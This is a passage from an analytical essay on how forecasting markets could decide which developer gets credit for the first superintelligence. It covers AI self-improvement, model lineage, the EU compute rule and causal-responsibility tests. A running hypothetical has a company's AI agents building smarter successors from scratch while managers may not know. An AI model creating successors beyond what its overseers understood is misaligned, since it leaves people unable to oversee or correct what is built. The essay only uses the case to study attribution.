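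A resolver would then have to decide which AI was the developer. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow home internet connection, with help from other companies' models, and ask whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen. If thousands of copies built Birch's first successor, its developer could be one AI or thousands. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", run by AIs and owned by humans. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so a resolver could at least identify the A-corp by name, but its human owner could still claim the credit.

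A question could instead offer "an AI system" as one of the answers, without specifying which AI. Nobody would have to count copies, but the criteria would again need a cut-off, this time for when that answer is correct rather than "Birch". For a forecasting site, the first view is probably the most practical, provided that the criteria specify how far back along the chain to go.

### The last human-designed system

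If the decisive system improved itself or another AI created it, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* assigns responsibility to the organisation that made "the last human-designed system in the causal chain". In the Birch case, that organisation is Birch if training Alder's model further counts as designing a system, and Alder if it doesn't.

Another clause in the market covers several AIs acting together and credits every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor. This works if three companies' models each did something the others couldn't. But if any two of the three would have been enough, no single one was necessary, so the clause credits nobody.

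The main weakness of the last-human-designed rule is that human design is a matter of degree. Suppose an AI goes through four versions, and the fourth is the superintelligence. People make 90% of the design changes in version 1, 50% in version 2, 10% in version 3 and none in version 4. Which version counts as the last human-designed one depends on the cut-off for people's share of the work, and on whether the resolver applies it to each version's changes or to its whole design.

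To compare the two, suppose that people designed everything in the system before version 1, and that each version replaces half of the existing design. Version 1 is then 95% human-designed, because people designed all of the old half and 90% of the new half. The same calculation gives 72.5% for version 2, about 41% for version 3 and about 21% for version 4.

| Human share required | Last human-designed version, by changes | Last human-designed version, by whole design |
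|---|---|---|
| Any at all | 3 | 4 |
| At least 25% | 2 | 3 |
| At least 50% | 2 | 2 |
| More than 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | None of the four | None of the four |

Even the difference between "at least half" and "more than half" can change who gets the credit. If one company had made all four versions, this wouldn't matter much, because that company would win in nearly every row. But if four different companies had made them, any of the four could win. The resolver would also have to decide how to count changes, since one new architecture may matter more than a thousand bug fixes.

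AI now does so much of the work at the leading laboratories that the rule may already be hard to apply. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Humans wrote only part of the rest, because it includes code that other software generated automatically. If design is measured by lines of code, the last Claude designed mostly by humans is an old model.

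Tasks are another possible measure besides code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to show how far AI, rather than people, is building its next version. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sorted about 15,000 tasks into categories and rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none. Claude also did the rating, so the figures are partly an AI's estimate of its own contribution.

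With the cut-off at half, the available measures disagree about whether people still design the latest models:

| Measure | Human share | Human-designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of merged code, Anthropic, May 2026 | Under 20% | No |
| Work that Claude doesn't lead, Anthropic, August 2026 | About 74% | Yes |
| Working time including agents' runtime, OpenAI, October 2026 | About 15% | No |
| Research ideas sampled for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | All | Yes |

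The working-time figure comes from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Adding the researcher's own workday brings the total to 6.7, so the human share is about 15%. Runtime is a poor measure of contribution because an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described an earlier version of this figure as days of "research output", which makes it sound more impressive than it is.

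The source of the ideas may be the best of these measures, but it is starting to shift too. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. METR, an independent AI evaluator, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, it found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. So the rule still covers today's models if "human-designed" means that people were essential to the main decisions, but probably not if it means that people did most of the work.

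A writer could avoid these percentages by crediting the organisation behind the last model whose training a person approved. Approval leaves a record, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. In the Birch case, the last approved training run was Birch's own work on Alder's model, so Birch would get the credit. But approval can become a formality. If an employee had clicked "yes" for each of the three successors without reading anything, the rule would count all three as Birch's work, although Birch would still get the credit either way.

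### How markets on self-improvement treat human help

The rules of several Manifold markets limit how much human help a self-improving system can receive. The strictest is Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles*, which allows no human intervention between cycles. The system must identify the type of change itself, so choosing from a list that people wrote doesn't count. Each cycle must also raise a benchmark score by at least 5%. The market, which had only two traders, gave a 50% chance that a system would do this before December 2029.

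The Darwin Gödel Machine may have come close to meeting the criteria in 2025. Its agents proposed their own changes over 80 rounds, and its SWE-bench score rose by 30 percentage points. Three gains of 5% could take a score of 20% to just over 23%, or to 35% if the rule means percentage points. A trader holding No could object that the result lacked the independent verification that the rules require. The payout could also depend on whether a branching archive of agents counts as "a single AI system", which the trader could dispute.

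Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* instead requires AI to supply roughly 50–80% or more of the "brainpower" in research and development at leading laboratories, though people may still set goals and oversee safety. The software must also become at least 100 times more efficient within five years. Reports that AI originally wrote most of the code in the laboratories' core training software would count as evidence. Anthropic's 80% figure comes close, but it covers the whole codebase. If AI makes researchers only two to five times as productive, the market resolves No. Seven traders put the chance of Yes at 66%.

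Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* allows limited human assistance, but each new system must exceed the intelligence of the people and AIs who produced it. Birch's successors could qualify even if staff had helped with all three. The price was 59% with 12 traders, and a later copy of the same market showed 78% with 15. That is higher than the software market's price, despite a deadline five years earlier. The looser rule on human help may be part of the reason, but with so few traders it is hard to tell.

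Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?* had 190 traders, who put the chance at 16%. The question allows a "minimal amount" of human prompting and scaffolding, and it counts improvements to code and memory outside the model, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Later versions must be better at making improvements than earlier ones, so a system that only gets better at other tasks doesn't qualify.

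These markets can all resolve without anyone naming a developer, so their rules on human help don't determine who gets the credit. Another Manifold market, on progress towards AI that can build better AI, resolves according to how the Forbes columnist Rob Toews judges his own prediction, even if the market's creator disagrees. It has no limit of its own on human help.

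## Which developer is credited when a system is built on another's model

Alder trained the base model, so Birch isn't the only company with a claim to credit for the third successor. The rules on self-improvement cover what happened after Birch's agents started work, so a question also needs an origin rule. This clause specifies which link gets the credit in a system's lineage, the chain of models, people and AI systems it descends from. Companies already build on each other's models in several ways, and an origin rule that works for one of these ways can give odd results for another.

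### How companies build on each other's models

In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning any other company's model. Users soon spotted references to Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind the final model came from the base model. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said it was proud to see Kimi "provide the foundation".

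Both descriptions can be accurate, but they suggest crediting different developers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the work as turning a strong general-purpose model into a coding specialist. If Composer 2 had been the first superintelligence, Moonshot could have argued that the general ability came from its Kimi model, and Cursor could have argued that Kimi alone was far below the threshold.

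The case also shows that a launch announcement isn't enough to establish which model a system was built on. Licences can help. A user in a Cursor forum thread, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, quoted a clause from Kimi's licence that requires large commercial products to display the model's name. The clause applies above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, so a smaller company, or one with a separate agreement, could use the model without displaying its name. Moonshot said Cursor was using Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership.

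Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained six smaller models on them. Each of the six started with weights from either Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama models, so each drew on the work of two developers. A company can also distil a model without having its weights, by sending it questions and training on the answers. A resolver who examines the resulting model's weights may then find little sign of whose model was used to produce the training data.

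Merging combines the weights of finished models and may need no further training. In April 2025 the German firm TNG made DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera by choosing and combining parts of two models that DeepSeek had trained. A scaffold, such as the software that Nvidia built around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Cases of stolen weights are harder to study because the people who steal them don't publish technical reports. In the best-known precedent, someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights online in 2023, soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. If a thief trained Birch's model further and produced a superintelligence, the thief would be credited under a rule that favours the last organisation to train the model, while Birch would be credited under a rule that favours the supplier of the weights, though it might not know the system existed.

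Joint development and acquisitions can make it hard to decide whom to credit, even when the technical history is clear. Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that SpaceX's AI unit and Cursor jointly introduced Grok 4.5 in July 2026. SpaceX had already signed a deal to buy Cursor after "jointly training a model" with it, according to The Stack. The $60 billion purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026). If a question were resolved by which companies introduced Grok 4.5, SpaceX and Cursor would both win, but if it were resolved by who owned the model at the end of August, only SpaceX would.

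### The clauses of the extinction market

Manifold's market on which organisation will be responsible if AI wipes out humanity has five clauses on attribution. Someone writing a question about superintelligence could reuse them by replacing "extinction" with "crossing the threshold".

| Clause | When it applies | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Primary attribution | Always | The developer of the system "most causally responsible" |
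| Successors | The decisive system improved itself, or another AI created it | The maker of the last human-designed system in the chain |
| Several agents | Several AI systems bring about the result together | Every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor |
| Derivatives | The system derives from an earlier model | The organisation responsible for the final system |
| Human use | People use the AI as a tool | The organisation that built the AI, unless the AI's role was trivial |

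The derivatives clause works well for ordinary further training. If the model Birch trained had itself crossed the threshold, Birch would get the credit, and Alder would get none for the base model. Composer 2 would likewise count as Cursor's.

When an AI creates a derivative, the derivative clause credits the final system in the chain, but the successor clause also applies and credits the last system that people designed. Both clauses apply to Birch's third successor, because AI agents built it and it descends from Alder's model. In the original case, both clauses credit Birch as long as its further training counts as designing a system.

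The conflict is plainer if a fourth company is involved. Suppose Dogwood, which makes scaffolds, licenses the trained model from Birch and runs the agents on its own computers, where they build the three successors. Dogwood owns the result. Birch is credited under the successor clause because it made the last human-designed system, but Dogwood is credited under the derivatives clause because it is responsible for the final system. A trader who bet on Birch could argue that the human-use clause also applies, since Dogwood was only using Birch's AI as a tool. A trader who bet on Dogwood could reply that the AI in that clause must be the third successor, which Birch did not build.

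The rules don't rank the clauses. Adding "if both apply, use the successor clause" would settle the question in Birch's favour, and the opposite rule would settle it in Dogwood's. The primary clause can't decide between the companies without a test of causal responsibility, which the market doesn't provide. The market allows several winners, so both companies could be named, but each clause on its own seems to call for a single organisation.

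The list of answers also creates problems. One option is a project by a "terrorist or rogue actor using open-source tools". If such a group trained an open model further, the derivatives clause would support that answer. If it only used the model, the credit would go to the model's maker under the human-use clause. The list also included xAI in May, three months after SpaceX absorbed it. Most traders would presumably treat a later Grok model as xAI's, but the rules don't cover what happens when an answer stops being a separate company.

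### Whether the scaffold's maker can win

Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* resolves according to the benchmark's verified leaderboard, but its rules didn't originally cover scaffolds (software built around a model). In April 2026 the market's creator realised that someone other than the model's maker might produce the winning entry. A blogger had reported scoring about 80% on the public games with a fairly simple scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That result wasn't verified, so it couldn't resolve the market, but a similar entry might be verified.

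The market's creator leaned towards counting only "relatively plain" language models, fearing that the market would otherwise depend on which lab first submitted software tailored to the benchmark. The creator also acknowledged having argued against this interpretation in an earlier market, and asked traders for suggestions.

One trader doubted that anybody could define scaffolding objectively and wanted to credit the lab whose model first reached 50%, ignoring objections about scaffolds unless the private test questions had leaked. Another suggested following the leaderboard and crediting whoever made the underlying model, with the payout split if several labs reached 50% together. A third proposed crediting the lab that had first released a model capable of reaching 50%, so that the order of submissions wouldn't decide the result.

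If the 100% score from Nvidia's scaffold for Claude Opus 5 had been verified, the market could have resolved to "Other", crediting Nvidia for the scaffold, or to Anthropic, crediting it for the model. Under the creator's preferred rule, the market would have stayed open, and OpenAI might have won with GPT-6 Astra.

The objection about definitions is strong, because modern models come with software that manages their memory and runs their tools, so a truly plain model is hard to find. But ignoring scaffolds is also a problem. If Dogwood's scaffold takes Alder's model from 30% to 100%, the announcement that "Alder reached 100%" leaves out the work that added 70 percentage points. A rule could allow any software that a model's own developer supplies and exclude everything else. That would be easier to apply, but a developer could then get credit for a scaffold by buying the company that wrote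 it.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

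The guidelines measure compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. For many large language models, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training. Suppose Alder's model has 500 billion weights and Alder trained it on 10 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a third of this is 10²⁵. Birch would therefore have to train the model on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens to become its provider. If Birch used 1.3 trillion, it would spend about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall well short.

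If Birch doesn't know how much compute Alder used and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, which can change the result. For models that the law treats as posing systemic risk, which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³. Birch's 4 × 10²⁴ would then make it the provider, even though its training was the same. This is an odd basis for deciding who developed a superintelligence, though it may be a sensible way to handle missing information.

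Cursor's models pass the test easily. If a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as Kimi's, or nine times the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into further training. If the other 15% is Moonshot's, the ratio is about 5.7, or 17 times the threshold. By this measure, Cursor would be the provider of both models if they count as general-purpose models and are on the European market.

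A chain of small changes can escape the rule. If three companies in turn each train a model further with 30% of the original compute, none crosses the one-third threshold, although together they almost double the compute behind the model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold.

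The rule also treats the kinds of derivative very differently:

- A merge may use almost no new compute, so a firm like TNG would fall below the one-third line. Yet the total for the merged model includes the compute that went into the weights it combines.
- A developer who distils a model doesn't have to include the compute used to train the parent model in the student's total.
- A scaffold involves no training. Its maker may count as the provider of an AI system that contains the model, while someone else remains the provider of the model.
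- For a model that a consortium commissions and puts on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself.

When the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats every later version as the same model. A large new training run started from scratch produces a new model. If Birch were already the provider, its first successor would probably still be the same model, because the agents kept training a copy of the existing weights. The second successor would be a new model because it was trained from scratch.

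The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the one-third threshold and says the guidelines aren't legally binding. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Even so, the rule decides who must document a model, and one company becoming a provider doesn't end another's role. If Birch qualified as a provider, its duties would cover only its own modification, and Alder would remain the provider of the base model. Cedar's secret system might have no provider until Cedar put it on the market or used it to provide a service.

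Compute is also a doubtful measure of how much a modification matters. A short training run could add the one ability a model lacked, while a long one could add very little. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, considers measuring the change in behaviour directly. A tester could compare what the original and modified models can do overall, or their answers to individual questions. The study acknowledges that it is hard to decide how much change makes a new model. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a legal test that combines compute with other criteria.

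For superintelligence, the change in behaviour seems a better guide than compute to whether further training was significant. If Alder's model fell below the threshold and Birch's training took it above, that training was significant whether it used 13% or 300% as much compute as Alder did. Testers would need to run both versions with the same scaffold. Otherwise, they might attribute the scaffold's effect to Birch's training.

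### Credit for AI mathematics

Mathematicians have similarly argued about who deserves credit for a proof when AI did much of the work. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge presented results that included a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced its proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, 12 hours later.

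Crediting the Euler result to a single company's AI would leave something out. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, took part in a personal capacity, and that he and Buckmaster used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Live Science reported that Buckmaster also credited the underlying ideas to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A market on "the first company to produce a singularity in the Euler equations" might have resolved to Anthropic for its employee and its model, to OpenAI for its tool, or to neither.

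OpenAI's own result came from inside one company, so its lineage looks simpler. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company spent "millions of dollars" on the effort. OpenAI attributes the proof to "an internal OpenAI system", but its researchers chose the problems, gave different groups of agents different versions of them, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. They also moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising.

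Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on the pair's work. OpenAI denied seeing any of it before publication and acknowledged the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. It said it thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. One developer's work could also enter a rival's system this way, and an outside resolver would have almost no chance of tracing it, since even OpenAI couldn't rule it out.

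The wording of the problem mattered too. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement allows a solution in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Scientific American concluded that this solves the problem as written, but that many experts imagine the problem without the force. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A market on who would solve Navier–Stokes first should therefore pay OpenAI if it follows the official wording, but Buckmaster and Alpöge if it requires a proof without the force.

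Companies don't agree on whose name belongs on a paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. For a question about developers, the first two conventions lead to much the same answer, because Anthropic makes Claude. The human-only convention could lead to a different answer. If two professors used Claude to design a superintelligence, they would be credited as its authors, and Anthropic would be treated as the supplier of a tool.

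A market could use a byline as a proxy because it is a public record. But companies choose their own bylines, and could do so with the market in mind. A contributor's name can easily be left out, as happened when Cursor launched Composer 2.

### Tests of causal contribution

Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have developed tests for who caused an outcome, and these could give meaning to a phrase like "most causally responsible". Suppose a system has Alder's base model, Birch's training and Dogwood's scaffold, but the base model with either of the other two would be enough to cross the threshold.

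The but-for test counts something as a cause if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. There would be no superintelligence without Alder's model, so Alder is a cause. Either Birch's training or Dogwood's scaffold would have been enough without the other, so Alder is the only cause under this test. That answer is incomplete, because Alder's model would have stayed below the threshold if neither Birch nor Dogwood had done anything.

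*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews several attempts to fix this. One is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a group of actual events that together were enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Alder and Birch form one such group, and Alder and Dogwood form another, so all three companies count as causes.

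Halpern objects mainly that the NESS test doesn't define "enough". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. The poison and Pamela's drinking the tea seem to be enough for her death, which would make Claire a cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright answers that the group of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that Pamela dies either way, so adding this condition doesn't make the group any more "enough" for her death.

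The definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl starts from a model made up of variables and equations for how they affect each other. Here the variables record whether each company made its contribution, and the system crosses the threshold if Alder and at least one of the others contributed. To test whether Birch is a cause, we can change other variables and check whether the outcome then depends on Birch. It does if we remove Dogwood's scaffold, so Birch is a cause. Dogwood is a cause for the same reason, and Alder is a cause because the outcome depends on it even without any changes. Further conditions limit which changes are allowed and exclude irrelevant details.

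This definition can also handle timing, if the causal model includes it. Suppose Birch's training took the system over the threshold in May, and Dogwood added its scaffold in June. The but-for test still doesn't count Birch as a cause, because the system would have crossed in June anyway. Halpern discusses the same problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the causal model records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Likewise, if it records which company's work took the system over the threshold, only Birch's training is a cause.

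The drawback is that the answer depends on how someone builds the causal model. Suppose, adapting Halpern's pollution example, that Alder's model needs 14 more points on a test, Birch's training adds 15 and Dogwood's scaffold adds 13. If Birch could only have trained the model fully or left it alone, Dogwood isn't a cause, because its 13 points never make the difference. But if Birch could have trained it less and added only 4 points, the scaffold would have made the difference, so Dogwood is a cause. Resolvers who agree on everything that happened could still disagree about what Birch could have done, and so about whether Dogwood is a cause.

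These tests only sort companies into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a scale from 0 to 1. A cause's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people must switch sides before one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the example with three companies, Alder's degree is 1. Birch and Dogwood each need one change, the removal of the other's work, so each has a degree of 1/2.

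These numbers add up to 2, so they can't serve directly as shares of a payout. Halpern admits the definition is naive and mentions alternatives, such as halving the degree with each extra change or giving some contributors more weight. He doesn't claim any one version suits every purpose.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does give shares that add up to 1. It imagines the companies joining one at a time and gives the credit to whichever one takes the system over the threshold. A company's share is the average of its credit over all possible orders:

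| Order of joining | Company that takes the system over the threshold |
|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Dogwood | Birch |
| Alder, Dogwood, Birch | Dogwood |
| Birch, Alder, Dogwood | Alder |
| Birch, Dogwood, Alder | Alder |
| Dogwood, Alder, Birch | Alder |
| Dogwood, Birch, Alder | Alder |

Alder gets four of the six orders, or 2/3, and Birch and Dogwood get 1/6 each. The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

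N is the set of companies (a different N from the one in the degree of responsibility), n is its size, and S is a group that doesn't include company i. The value v of a group is 1 if its contributions are enough to cross the threshold and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

| Test | Alder | Birch | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
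| NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The Shapley shares depend on facts that have little to do with anyone's work. If ten companies had each added something that was enough on its own, Alder's share would rise to 10/11 without Alder having done anything more, and each of the ten would get 1/110.

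Acquisitions can also change the shares, even when the three contributions stay the same. If Alder bought Dogwood, the merged company could cross the threshold without Birch, so its share would be 1 and Birch's would fall from 1/6 to 0. If Birch bought Dogwood instead, Alder and Birch would each get 1/2, although Birch and Dogwood together had only 1/3 before the sale. A question that used Shapley shares would therefore have to list the separate companies as of a stated date, presumably the date when each contribution was made.

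Alder's large share depends on the assumption that nobody else's base model would have worked. But Birch might have been able to download an equally good one from another company, and then Alder would no longer be a cause under the but-for test. Alder would still be a cause under the NESS test, which is based only on what actually happened, because Birch did use Alder's model. The NESS test seems better for assigning credit, since a company doesn't lose its role in a product just because a competitor could have supplied the same part.

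All the tests need a limit on how far back to trace causes. The system wouldn't exist without chips and electricity, so a but-for test with no limit would also credit chipmakers and power companies. Lawyers distinguish causes from background conditions, such as the oxygen in a forest fire. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, anything left out of the list of possible causes can't count as a cause. A question writer can set a similar limit by naming the kinds of contribution that qualify, such as training or scaffolding.

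Another legal principle could rule out crediting Alder. If Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob maliciously throws a cigarette into it, the law doesn't treat Anne as a cause of the fire, because Bob's deliberate act came in between. Birch deliberately trained the model after Alder had published it, so Alder might not count as a cause of the superintelligence either. Whether it matters that Birch never meant to build a superintelligence is a separate question. But this principle protects careless people from blame for what others do on purpose. It's less clear that a company should lose credit because somebody deliberately built on its work, since companies usually publish their weights so that others can do so.

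A resolver may also be unsure of the facts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Dogwood's scaffold would have been enough without Birch's training, and a 50% chance that it added nothing. If it added nothing, Alder and Birch were both essential and would each have a Shapley share of 1/2. Averaging the two possibilities gives Alder 7/12, Birch 1/3 and Dogwood 1/12. Testers could reduce the uncertainty by running the system without each part in turn, if they had access to every version.

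### One winner, several winners or shares

A market can credit one company, several companies in full, or several companies with a share each. A single winner is the easiest to understand, because the probabilities add up to 100% and each one is the chance that a given company will win. But other companies' real contributions then get no credit. If the company with the largest Shapley share won, Alder would win in the three-company example, and makers of widely used base models would tend to win.

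Allowing several full winners avoids that, but makes the prices harder to interpret. In the extinction market, the probabilities add up to 365%. If the traders were consistent, this would mean they expected between three and four answers on average to resolve Yes. But the market has only nine traders, so perhaps few people have bothered to correct the prices. The number of winners also depends heavily on the causal test. "Necessary contributors" would include only Alder under the but-for test, but all three companies under the NESS test. With a loose enough test, Nvidia could win in nearly every scenario because it makes the chips, and its price would be little help in judging who was ahead.

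Splitting credit reflects joint work better. A trader with 100 Birch shares would receive about 17 mana if Birch got 1/6 of the credit, and nobody would have to treat Birch as having done everything or nothing. But a price of 40% could then mean either a 40% chance of full credit or near-certainty of 40% of the credit. Experts and readers similarly confused shares with probabilities over the LEAP survey. Splitting credit also gives traders more to argue about, because moving Birch from 1/6 to 1/4 would change every payout.

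The best choice depends on why someone is asking. A person who wants to know which company will control the first superintelligence learns little from a market that pays out on Alder, which may have no access to the system. They would learn more from a question with a single winner, chosen by who ran the final training or owned the result. A person who wants to know whether publishing weights could lead to a superintelligence does care about Alder, and needs a question about whose base model the system descends from. Two single-winner questions would give both people a price they could interpret. They would also be easier to resolve than one question with shares, because the resolver would have to trace the lineage but not measure how much each model in it contributed.

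## Whether a developer who did not expect the result developed it

Birch told its agents to improve a product, and nobody at the company expected a superintelligence. A trader who bet on Cedar could accept that the lineage runs through Birch but still argue that the result merely happened on Birch's computers and that Birch didn't develop it.

Question writers use "develop", "create", "build" and "produce" almost interchangeably, but these verbs suggest different things about what a company intended. If the criteria require a particular state of mind, the resolver also has to find out what Birch's staff were thinking.

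### Intending, foreseeing and not knowing

Birch could have had one of four attitudes to the result. It intended a superintelligence if that was its goal, or its chosen means to a goal. It foresaw one if its staff wanted something else but were nearly certain that the agents would build one. It was reckless if its staff knew there was a serious risk of one and went ahead without a good enough reason. It was ignorant if nobody thought of the possibility or took it seriously. American criminal law uses a similar scale, so the same death can be a murder or an accident depending on what the killer knew.

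If the staff put the chance of a superintelligence at 95% before they started the agents, most people would say they foresaw it. Most would call them reckless if they put it at 20%, and ignorant if they put it at one in a million. Someone who thinks a result has a 20% chance doesn't expect it, so "Birch did not expect this" could describe either recklessness or ignorance. A company may not have a single estimate. A safety researcher could have written a memo warning of a 20% chance, and the chief executive might never have read it.

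"Produce" and "create" seem to fit all four attitudes, since factories produce waste heat and a dropped match can create a fire. "Build" suggests a plan, and it sounds odd to say that somebody accidentally built a bridge. "Develop" suggests sustained work towards something, though perhaps not towards the thing that resulted. In 1856 the chemist William Perkin was trying to make quinine, a malaria drug, and got a purple dye instead. He saw its value and went into business. Few people would object to saying that he developed the dye.

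Penicillin is a harder case. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria, but historians usually credit a team at Oxford with developing the drug more than a decade later. If "developed" is used in this sense, "Birch developed a superintelligence" might become true only after Birch's staff had noticed the third successor and spent some months making it usable.

### One act under several descriptions

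The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into the tank of a house. In one act, he is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people in the house. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is filling the tank intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally. Anscombe's test for whether an act is intentional was whether the question "Why are you doing that?" applies. It doesn't if the honest reply is "I didn't know I was." Birch's managers could explain why they were improving the product, but if asked why they were creating a superintelligence, they would have said they didn't know they were.

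Donald Davidson argued from such cases that a person is the agent of an act if the act is intentional under at least one description, which helps to settle who gets credit. If I pour away a cup of coffee because I think it is tea, I have still poured away the coffee, since I meant to empty the cup. If somebody jogs my arm and the coffee spills, I haven't done anything. Birch's managers meant to run the agents, so if running them was also creating a superintelligence, Birch created one, though not intentionally. If thieves had run the agents on Birch's servers, Birch would not have created it, as with the jogged arm.

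The grammar of these verbs supports Davidson. Oedipus married Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, so he married his mother, even though he didn't intend to. Similarly, if Birch developed the third successor, and the third successor is the first superintelligence, then Birch developed the first superintelligence. Substituting one description for another in this way fails only after words like "intended to" or "tried to". A question about which company will develop the first superintelligence therefore doesn't depend on intent unless its author adds that condition.

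A trader who bet on Cedar would do better to dispute that Birch developed the third successor at all. The managers may not have known that the agents were building successors, so the one decision to start the agents is weak grounds for calling the result Birch's act.

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, also separates intended results from foreseen ones. It permits some acts that have a bad effect, if the act isn't wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect isn't the means to the good one, and the benefit is large enough. The standard example compares a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with a pilot who bombs civilians to spread terror. The doctrine may excuse the first pilot, but he still killed the civilians. Likewise, a company that foresaw a superintelligence without intending it can't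 use the doctrine to deny having created it.

The doctrine is more useful for deciding what a company aimed at, because it treats a chosen means as intended. If Birch's managers decided to improve their product by having the agents build something cleverer than any engineer, they intended a superintelligence, even if they cared only about the product.

### How a good or bad outcome changes the answer

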